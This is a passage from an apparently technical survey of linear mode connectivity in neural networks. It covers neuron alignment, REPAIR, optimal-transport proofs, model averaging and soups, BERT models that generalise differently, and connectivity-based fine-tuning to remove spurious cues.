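The variance is unchanged only if the correlation r is 1. Jordan and colleagues found that r is typically about 0.4 for aligned neurons, so the variance falls by 30%. If it fell by another 30% at every layer, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but measurements confirm that the variance keeps shrinking in deeper layers. In an averaged 35-layer network, it was almost zero by the last layer, so the network responded almost identically to every image.

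The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each neuron's or channel's signal so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. If the two networks' signals have a correlation of 0.4, REPAIR multiplies the first layer's signals by about 1.2. Computing the corrections takes about 5,000 training examples and no further training.

| | Midpoint accuracy after alignment | After REPAIR as well | Remaining barrier |
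|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% | 1.5 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% | 20.1 points |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% | 12.9 points |

The earlier results differ because the networks used different normalisation layers. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which applies fixed scales after training and so doesn't restore the lost variance. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals separately for each image and so partly compensates for the loss. In aligned ResNet-20 networks at eight times the usual width, midpoint accuracy before repair was 90.3% with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. Repair raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%.

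Much of the effect of depth also seems to come from lost variance. The barrier between aligned VGG networks grew as the number of layers rose from 11 to 19, but with repair it stayed small and roughly constant. Repair changes the weights, so a repaired network no longer lies exactly on the straight line between the two original networks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore support a slightly weaker claim than the original conjecture.

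### A proof for wide trained networks

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the conjecture for trained networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses the mean-field description from the previous section, which treats the N neurons of a wide trained network as nearly independent draws from a single distribution. The neurons of two separately trained networks are then two sets of draws from the same distribution.

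We can pair up two large samples from one distribution so that partners are close together. Suppose each network has three neurons with one weight each, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 in the first network and 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 in the second. In the given order, partners differ by up to 0.6. If we sort the second list into 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, every pair differs by 0.1. Optimal transport is the mathematical theory of such pairings when each item has many coordinates.

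The theorem is that for any tolerance and any failure probability δ, if N is large enough and the steps are small enough for that N, then with probability at least 1 − δ some reordering of network B gives

|f(x; tW_A + (1 − t)W_B) − [t f(x; W_A) + (1 − t) f(x; W_B)]| ≤ tolerance

for every t between 0 and 1 and almost every input x. In words, averaging the weights does nearly the same as averaging the outputs. It follows that the squared loss has almost no barrier along the line.

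The theorem assumes that both networks' initial weights come from the same distribution, that both networks train for the same time, and that inputs and initial weights are bounded. It also assumes a bounded activation function, such as the sigmoid. This rules out ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues mention a weaker condition that could replace the assumption of a bounded activation.

For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues have to assume that the weights of different neurons in a layer are independent. This is true at initialisation, but they don't prove it for deep networks after training. The width they require depends on the dimension of the weight distribution. In k dimensions, the typical distance between matched neurons shrinks roughly as N^(−1/k), where N is the number of neurons in the layer, so halving the distance takes 2ᵏ times as many neurons. Realistic widths can be enough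 only if trained weights stay close to a set of much lower dimension. In experiments on MNIST, they found that this dimension correlates with linear connectivity.

Extra width may not reduce the barrier steadily. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies two-layer ReLU students that imitate a teacher network and finds that the barrier after reordering follows a double descent. As width grows, the barrier falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

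### One order for each pair, or one for all

Sharma and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "connected after reordering". Weak connectivity means that any two networks can be joined by some reordering, which may differ from pair to pair. Strong connectivity means that each network can be given a single order that joins it to all the others. Only strong connectivity would put all the networks in one basin, but earlier matching experiments had tested only pairs.

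Sharma and colleagues tested strong connectivity by training three networks, A, B and C. They aligned A and B to C, then measured the barrier between A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it remained much higher than when A and B were aligned directly to each other. They still conjecture that strong connectivity holds at much greater widths. At the widths tested, the three networks did not end up in one basin, though they might have with a better matching algorithm.

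A single reordering works for a pair of networks throughout training. Sharma and colleagues aligned two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied the same reordering to saved copies from earlier epochs. The error barrier between copies from the same epoch was always between 3 and 8 points, compared with about 70 points between the unaligned trained networks. But when they ran weight matching directly on the early copies, it failed until about epoch 80. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training. These results suggest that in at least some of the early failures in *Git Re-Basin*, a good reordering existed but the search didn't find it.

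They also found that alignment is distinct from stability to SGD noise. In some settings, runs from a shared start became linearly connected but alignment failed for separate starts, and in others the reverse happened.

### Moving a mask to another network

If a lottery ticket's mask depends on neuron order, reordering should make it usable in a different network. Sharma and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10:

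1. Train network A, prune it iteratively and save the masks.
2. Train network B at full size from a different initialisation, and align it to A.
3. Rewind the reordered B to its early weights, apply one of A's masks and train again.

With this procedure, B matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 6.8% of its weights. Without the reordering, A's masks failed at every sparsity tested. The transferred masks also worked at higher sparsities than masks made by pruning B itself in one shot.

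A mask is therefore not tied to one set of random starting weights. It indicates which connections matter, but only in terms of A's neuron order. This offers one reason tickets do worse after reinitialisation, since the new starting weights give the neurons different roles and the mask then keeps the wrong connections. It also fits the account of Paul and colleagues, in which a mask is useful if training can return to the low-loss region the mask came from.

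Reusing A's mask avoids repeated rounds of pruning on B, but B must still be fully trained as a dense network to find the reordering. Pruning to 6.8% of the weights takes twelve rounds when each round removes 20% of those remaining, so reusing A's mask for many other networks could save a lot of computation.

The reordering found on the dense networks also aligned their pruned versions, and it left lower barriers than matching the pruned networks directly. The dense weights seem to contain information about neuron roles that the matching algorithms can't recover from the few weights left after pruning.

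### Width without reordering

Ito and colleagues questioned whether neuron order matters at all in very wide networks. They averaged independently trained networks without aligning them and compared the results with those from weight matching. For the convolutional networks, they also recalculated the batch normalisation statistics after averaging.

The averaged networks usually predicted the right labels but with too little confidence, so Ito and colleagues also multiplied all the output scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant on a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. The table shows the barriers at the midpoint.

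| | Width | Accuracy barrier, no reordering | Accuracy barrier, reordered | Loss barrier, no reordering | Loss barrier, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 points | 0.0 points | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 points | 7.0 points | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 0.087 | 0.173 |

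In three of the four cases, the average barrier was higher with reordering. This is weak evidence that reordering raises the barrier, because the averages come from only three pairs of networks and the barriers vary widely between pairs. Two of the barriers without reordering are also above the 2-point limit that Frankle and colleagues used. But applying a random reordering before averaging did no harm, so the networks' connection can't be due to a chance match between their neurons.

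These results are closer to earlier work than they appear. Entezari and colleagues had already seen barriers shrink in very wide shallow networks before any reordering. The new finding is that this can also happen in deep networks. Entezari and colleagues had seen no benefit from width there, but they had tested smaller widths and trained without weight decay, which turns out to matter.

Ito and colleagues explain the effect by a formula for the output of each layer. Let f_ℓ(W) be the output of layer ℓ in a network with weights W. In sufficiently wide networks, they find that approximately

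f_ℓ(λW_A + (1 − λ)W_B) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(W_A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(W_B)

The two networks thus run side by side in the blended one, but their signals get weaker with every layer. If the networks have four layers, the output scores at the midpoint of the line are an eighth of the average of the two networks' scores. The blended network still predicts the same labels as an ensemble that averages those scores, and multiplying its scores by eight restores their size.

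The two-neuron example from the background section shows how this works if we add two idle neurons. Let network A compute x with its first two neurons, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let network B compute x with its last two. Each network's other neurons are (0, 0). A fraction t of the way from A to B, the output is

[(1 − t)² + t²]x

At the midpoint the output is x/2, which has the right sign, and doubling it gives exactly x. When both networks used the same two neurons in opposite orders, the midpoint output was zero, so no rescaling could recover x.

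The formula holds exactly in networks without biases if they meet two conditions. First, each network's weights must give zero when applied to the other network's signals. Multiplying the blended weights by the blended signals gives four terms, and this condition removes the two that mix the networks. Second, applying ReLU to the blend of the two networks' input sums must give the same result as blending their ReLU outputs, which it does if different neurons are active in each network, as in the example.

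Both conditions are easier to meet if the weight matrices have low rank, so that a layer's outputs vary in only a few directions. Most neurons in such a layer are nearly idle, and in wide networks the active neurons of A and B rarely coincide. Strong weight decay encourages low rank. Ito and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.003. When they lowered it to 0.0001, both conditions failed in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 and large barriers returned, so width alone is not enough.

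Moving a wide network in a random direction, by the distance between two trained networks, hardly affected its accuracy. This could mean that wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. But a random change of fixed total size spreads thinly over many weights, so the result is only weak evidence about moving toward another trained network. General tolerance also wouldn't explain why the signals shrink and the output scores need rescaling.

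According to Ito and colleagues, averaging works here because the two networks are so different that they barely interact. Weight matching, by contrast, makes the networks as similar as possible so that their average resembles both.

### Symmetries that remain, and symmetries beyond order

Another way to test the role of neuron order is to build networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. One method fixes some of the weights at constant random values, with a different pattern for each neuron. Swapping two neurons then changes the function, so one might expect separate training runs to give each neuron the same role. Some, but not all, of these methods produce straight low-loss paths without alignment.

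Bürgin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the inputs a layer receives. These often vary in only a few directions, so neurons with different fixed weights may still be able to compute the same functions on them. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels.

Suppose two quantities p and q reach a layer as four inputs, (p, εp, q, εq). Neuron 1 receives only the first and last inputs, and neuron 2 receives only the middle two. One neuron should compute p and the other q.

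| | Sum of squared weights if ε = 1 | If ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 computes p, neuron 2 computes q | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 computes q, neuron 2 computes p | 2 | 200 |

The architecture is equally asymmetric in both columns. But if ε = 1, the two arrangements need weights of the same size, so the result depends on the random initialization and separate runs may end up with different arrangements. If ε = 0.1, the second arrangement needs weights of 10 instead of 1. Weight decay penalises large weights, and gradient training tends to produce smaller ones even without it, so most runs should end up with the first arrangement.

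In general, Bürgin and colleagues define the cost of a function for a given neuron as the length of the shortest weight vector that computes it on the inputs that occur. If the layer's inputs fill a k-dimensional space, they can describe the function by a vector a with k entries. For neuron i, the cost is

√[(a − vᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ (a − vᵢ)]

where vᵢ comes from the neuron's fixed weights and Sᵢ measures how easily its trainable weights can change its response in each direction. (The formula uses a generalised inverse if the neuron can't respond to some directions at all.) A neuron's role is identifiable across runs if giving its function to another neuron would cost much more. In that case, they show, one can merge the hidden layers of separate runs without alignment, and they derive when the merged networks also lie on a straight low-loss path. So breaking the symmetry on paper is not enough, because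 the data can restore it.

Transformers have more symmetries than neuron order alone. Because attention depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key matrix without changing the function. Reordering is a special case of this, so two transformers could compute the same function even though no reordering would make their weights match.

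Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues with first achieving linear mode connectivity between transformers, in 2025, using a broader class of symmetries that includes reordering. Still, even the aligned GPT-2 models in the previous section had much higher barriers on straight lines than on paths with one bend. The original conjecture, which allows only reordering, therefore seems too narrow for transformers.

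### A small rise near the ends

Barriers measure the worst network on a line, but some networks on the line are slightly better than those at its ends. For each of several widths, Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and formed 50 pairs. They aligned each pair with weight matching and measured test accuracy near both ends of the line joining them. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over the nearer end, at positions chosen using the training data.

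| Width | Aligned pairs | Unaligned pairs | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.053 points | −0.041 points | −0.009 points |
| 8× | 0.118 points | −0.041 points | −0.012 points |
| 16× | 0.181 points | −0.073 points | −0.002 points |

At 16 times the usual width, the best position was a tenth of the way along the line. The gain was small, about 18 more correct labels in 10,000 test images, but consistent across pairs. The gain was negligible at the usual width and at double width, and it was smaller at 32 times the usual width than at 16.

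Kiss and colleagues tested several simple versions of the idea that the gain comes from regularisation, since a small disturbance might undo some overfitting, and none reproduced it. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, as the table shows. Neither did moving towards an artificial network that was equally far away in every weight, but in the opposite direction for a random half of them. Rescaling a network's output scores and adding noise to imitate the effect brought no significant improvement, and a more flexible version of the noise lowered accuracy.

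The gain doesn't seem to come from copying B's predictions either. Where moving towards B corrected a mistake, the new answer matched B's top prediction on about 41 images per pair, and that of an unrelated third network on about 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that B provides "informed" regularisation, but they don't establish the mechanism.

The effect was stronger in less accurate networks. Removing 95% of the weights in one step lowered average accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the gain was then about 1.6 points. Whatever its cause, the gain depends on alignment, so reordering has some effect beyond that of width alone. These networks were trained with a weak weight decay of 0.0001, and Ito and colleagues found that their mechanism fails in ResNet-20 at that value.

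### How to separate the explanations

The existing experiments are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Entezari and colleagues used no weight decay, Ainsworth and colleagues used 0.0005 with layer normalisation, and Ito and colleagues used 0.003 with batch normalisation. A fairer comparison would use one architecture and one kind of normalisation, vary width and weight decay independently, and measure every pair of networks with and without alignment.

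A sharper test would reorder the same trained pair in two opposite ways. The first reordering would match B's neurons to similar ones in A, as weight matching does. The second would place B's active neurons wherever A's are nearly idle. The two explanations predict different results:

| | Barriers come from mismatched neurons | Barriers come from overlapping active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Similar neurons matched | Low barrier | High barrier |
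| Active neurons kept apart | High barrier | Low barrier once the output scores are rescaled |

The test would be most informative at moderate widths, where the two networks' active neurons overlap by chance but enough idle neurons remain to separate them. It would also need to measure how much the signals shrink at the midpoint. Two well-matched networks should lose little signal there, while two whose active neurons are merely kept separate should lose about half at every layer.

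Both reorderings might produce a low barrier, but for unrelated reasons. Either would satisfy the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues for that pair of networks, since the conjecture requires only that some suitable order exists. Finding a reordering that removes a barrier therefore doesn't by itself show that the two networks learned the same neurons in a different order.

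## Do connected networks compute the same function?

Every network on a low-loss path makes few mistakes, but they may not all make the same ones. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate might agree on every image, or they might disagree on 20% of images if they never get the same one wrong.

### Comparing predictions

The simplest comparison is the disagreement rate, the share of test examples on which two networks predict different labels. Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, so Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, divide this rate by the error rate. They also work out how often two networks would disagree if they made their mistakes independently. With accuracies a and b and C classes, the rate is

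a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover examples that only one network classifies correctly, and the last covers examples that both misclassify but assign to different classes. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the disagreement rate is 18.9%.

A second test is whether an ensemble of the two networks is more accurate than either network alone, since averaging the predictions of two copies of the same function changes nothing. A third is to compare the networks' predictions on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training data. Networks that agree on familiar images may disagree on shifted ones.

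### Independent networks and the curves between them

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Copies saved at different points in one training run made similar predictions, while the predictions of networks trained from different starting weights differed much more. New networks sampled around a single trained one could be far from it in weight space and still make almost the same predictions. The starting weights and the order of the data both made runs differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect.

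The difference was also clear on photographs of house numbers, which the CIFAR-10 networks had never seen. Fort and colleagues measured how far the predicted probabilities of five networks spread around their average. The spread was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for copies from one run. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) likewise finds that independent networks all have low loss on familiar data but notably different loss surfaces on unfamiliar data.

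Garipov and colleagues found that two independently trained ResNet-164 networks disagreed on 20.0% of CIFAR-100 test images. Each was about 78.5% accurate, so they would have disagreed on 38% if their mistakes were independent. The networks therefore share many mistakes but are far from computing the same function.

They also tested the low-loss curve between two such networks by averaging the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along. The ensemble's error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From 40% of the way, the error was as low as that of an ensemble of the two ends. Averaging networks that compute the same function with rescaled weights could not produce this gain, so the function must change along the curve. Fort and colleagues confirmed this on another low-loss path, where accuracy stayed nearly constant but the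 networks' agreement with the predictions of the ends changed.

This result inspired Fast Geometric Ensembling, a way to build ensembles that takes little compute and doesn't need a curve. It takes a mostly trained network, repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate over a few epochs, and saves a copy at each low point. On CIFAR-100, such an ensemble had an error of 20.2%, against 21.5% for a single ResNet-164 trained for equally long. Two copies from one run gave different predictions on only 14.6% of images, so they were less diverse than independent networks. With three times the training, the method still had a lower error than three independent networks on CIFAR-100 (18.2% against 18.6%), but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (4.0% against 3.8%).

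### Averaging fine-tuned models

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are much more alike. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to classify chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier on the straight line between two fine-tuned networks. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

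| | Two fine-tuned networks | Two trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Distance between weights, chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Feature similarity in first layer, chest X-rays | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Feature similarity in last block, chest X-rays | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Feature similarity is 1 if two layers represent the images in the same way, up to rotation and scale. The fine-tuned networks also shared more of their mistakes. But the low similarity in their last block shows that two networks can be linearly connected and still process images differently.

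A short calculation suggests why averaging their weights can work. Let two networks start at W₀ and change by δ₁ and δ₂ during fine-tuning. If the changes are small, the output is nearly linear in the weights:

f(W₀ + δ) ≈ f(W₀) + ∇f(W₀) · δ

The network with the average weights then gives nearly the average of the two networks' outputs. For example, suppose fine-tuning changes a neuron's input and output weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) in one network and (1, 1.1) in the other. Both versions output 1.1x for positive x, and the averaged neuron, (1.05, 1.05), outputs 1.1025x. The averaged network therefore works like an ensemble but takes no more computation to run than a single network. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that it may also lie nearer the centre of a flat low-loss region and generalise better.

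In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average the weights of several copies of a pretrained model fine-tuned with different training settings. According to Kiss and colleagues, this improves accuracy and robustness. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions, and Kiss and colleagues combined the two methods on aligned, independently trained networks. They consistently got higher accuracy than from averaging predictions alone.

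*Model Merging* also covers models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same starting weights. It interprets the change in each model's weights as approximately a gradient step on that model's task, so adding the changes together resembles taking a step on all the tasks at once.

### Text classifiers that generalise differently

Model soups work less well for text classifiers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) suggests this may be because fine-tuned text models can end up in separate low-loss regions. The study compared 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the output layer.

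Grouping the models by convexity gap produced two clusters, with low gaps inside each cluster and high gaps between them. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models, so it can detect bumps that the usual barrier misses. If the loss along a line goes 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.2.

They then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the doctor". The words are the same, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so a model that only checks for shared words gets such pairs wrong. They ran similar experiments on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The QQP and CoLA scores in the table are out of 1.

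| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, same words but a different meaning | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary test | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, scrambled word order | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary test | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the two clusters had nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary test, but the larger cluster did three times as well on the misleading pairs. It still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. It also had its own weakness, a tendency to accept any sentence that formed a grammatical part of the first one. Juneja and colleagues conclude that one cluster relies on shortcuts based on syntax and the other on which words appear, regardless of their order.

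Several checks support this reading. The sharpness of the loss around each model predicted its behaviour poorly. Aligning the neurons within each attention head changed nothing, because their original order was already the best match. On QQP, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training continued, so more training would probably not have merged the clusters.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the clusters differed more clearly on the ordinary test than on the scrambled one, so the clustering may partly reflect overall model quality. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one of the 48 models. Plain distance between weights also separated the models well, so the barrier may not explain the difference between clusters.

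The clusters also depend on how the models were trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. It did better on the misleading pairs and showed no clear clusters, although its barriers were about as high as BERT's. Training the new output layer before the rest of BERT mostly eliminated the clusters.

A low-loss curve could still connect BERT models from different clusters, but performance on the misleading pairs got worse along the curve. Equal loss on ordinary data therefore did not guarantee equal performance on shifted data.

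The language-model experiments by Kwok and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured barriers and paths, but they don't settle whether models on opposite sides of a barrier generalise differently.

### Barriers and unwanted cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested the link between barriers and mechanisms using cues they could control. They define a network's mechanisms by the input features it depends on. A network is invariant to a feature if changing that feature doesn't raise its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same features. By this definition, two networks can be mechanistically similar even if their internal computations differ.

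In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 training image had a small box added whose position indicated the label. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box. A low-loss curve could connect such a network to one trained without boxes, but a straight line between them did not keep the loss low, even after alignment. Networks along the curve differed in how they responded when the box was moved or removed.

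They then fine-tuned the box-reliant networks on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the networks generally stayed linearly connected to their starting points and kept relying on the box. Large learning rates produced a barrier and changed the networks' behaviour. Even a small rate had both effects if every original training image had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing useful about the images themselves.

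This suggested a method for removing an unwanted cue, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It minimises the sum of three terms:

- the loss on a small set of clean images
- a barrier term, which pushes the loss on the line back to the original network towards 1
- an invariance term, which makes the average features of each class similar with and without the cue.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy when 80% of the original training images had a box and 2,500 clean images were available for fine-tuning. A network that ignores the box should have the same accuracy in the first two columns and about 10% in the last.

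| | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| CBFT | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 71.6% | 66.3% | 23.5% |
| CBFT without the invariance term | 69.3% | 68.1% | 9.7% |

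After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classifies clean images accurately but still depends on the cue, so a clean test set would not reveal this. CBFT removes nearly all of this dependence. The comparison somewhat favours CBFT because it also uses the original images with boxes, while the other methods fine-tune only on clean images.

The barrier term was less important here than the theory suggests, since the invariance term alone produced most of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, however, the barrier term was essential. Without it, the network still followed the cue on 95.1% of replaced images, compared with 27.9% for the full method. But 27.9% is far above the 1% expected by chance, so CBFT doesn't always remove a cue completely. A barrier also doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right new mechanism. In a third data set, networks trained without the invariance term learned to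 avoid the label that the cue indicated.

### From connection to mechanism, and back

It is tempting to infer that linearly connected networks use the same mechanism. A small example shows that this can fail. Let each image have a shape s and a background b, both either 1 or −1, and let them always be equal in the training data. Network A outputs s and network B outputs b. At a fraction t of the way from A to B, the network outputs

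(1 − t)s + tb

which is correct on every training image. But if we put a shape of 1 on a background of −1, A outputs 1 and B outputs −1.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but doubt they matter in practice, because a network would learn both features if the two were equally simple. In this example, gradient descent from zero weights would end at ½s + ½b. Their argument doesn't cover networks trained on different data, where only the shape or only the background predicts the label.

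They prove that a barrier must exist between networks that use features of different complexity if each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, all with the same positive output weight. Suppose a neuron's input sum is 2 in one network and −2 in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1, but a neuron with the averaged weights receives 0 and outputs 0. Averaging the weights can never raise a neuron's output above the average of the two original outputs, so no other neuron can make up the shortfall. Zero loss along the line between the networks therefore requires matching neurons to be active on the same inputs, which is impossible when the features differ in complexity. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary networks, where output weights can be negative and the shortfalls can cancel.

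Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as support for their main conjecture, but the two also differ. Under the theorem, certain differences in mechanism imply a barrier. The conjecture is the converse, that if no reordering of neurons can remove a barrier, the mechanisms are different.

Some evidence counts against the conjecture too. Kiss and colleagues found large barriers between ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width even after alignment, although the networks had the same architecture, data and training method. The REPAIR correction also removed most of the barrier between aligned ResNet-18 networks without changing which features the two original networks use. A defender of the conjecture could reply that a better alignment exists or that the networks differ in some untested feature, though no experiment could refute the conjecture if the second reply were allowed for every barrier.

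Connectivity is therefore evidence about a network's mechanism, but for a known cue such as the box, it is more reliable to change the cue and see whether accuracy falls. Connectivity would be more useful for detecting shortcuts that nobody has thought to test. The MNLI experiment is the most encouraging case, because Juneja and colleagues found the clusters from ordinary data, without using the misleading sentence pairs. Even so, models in the larger cluster varied widely on those pairs, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so models in the same cluster didn't necessarily generalise equally well.
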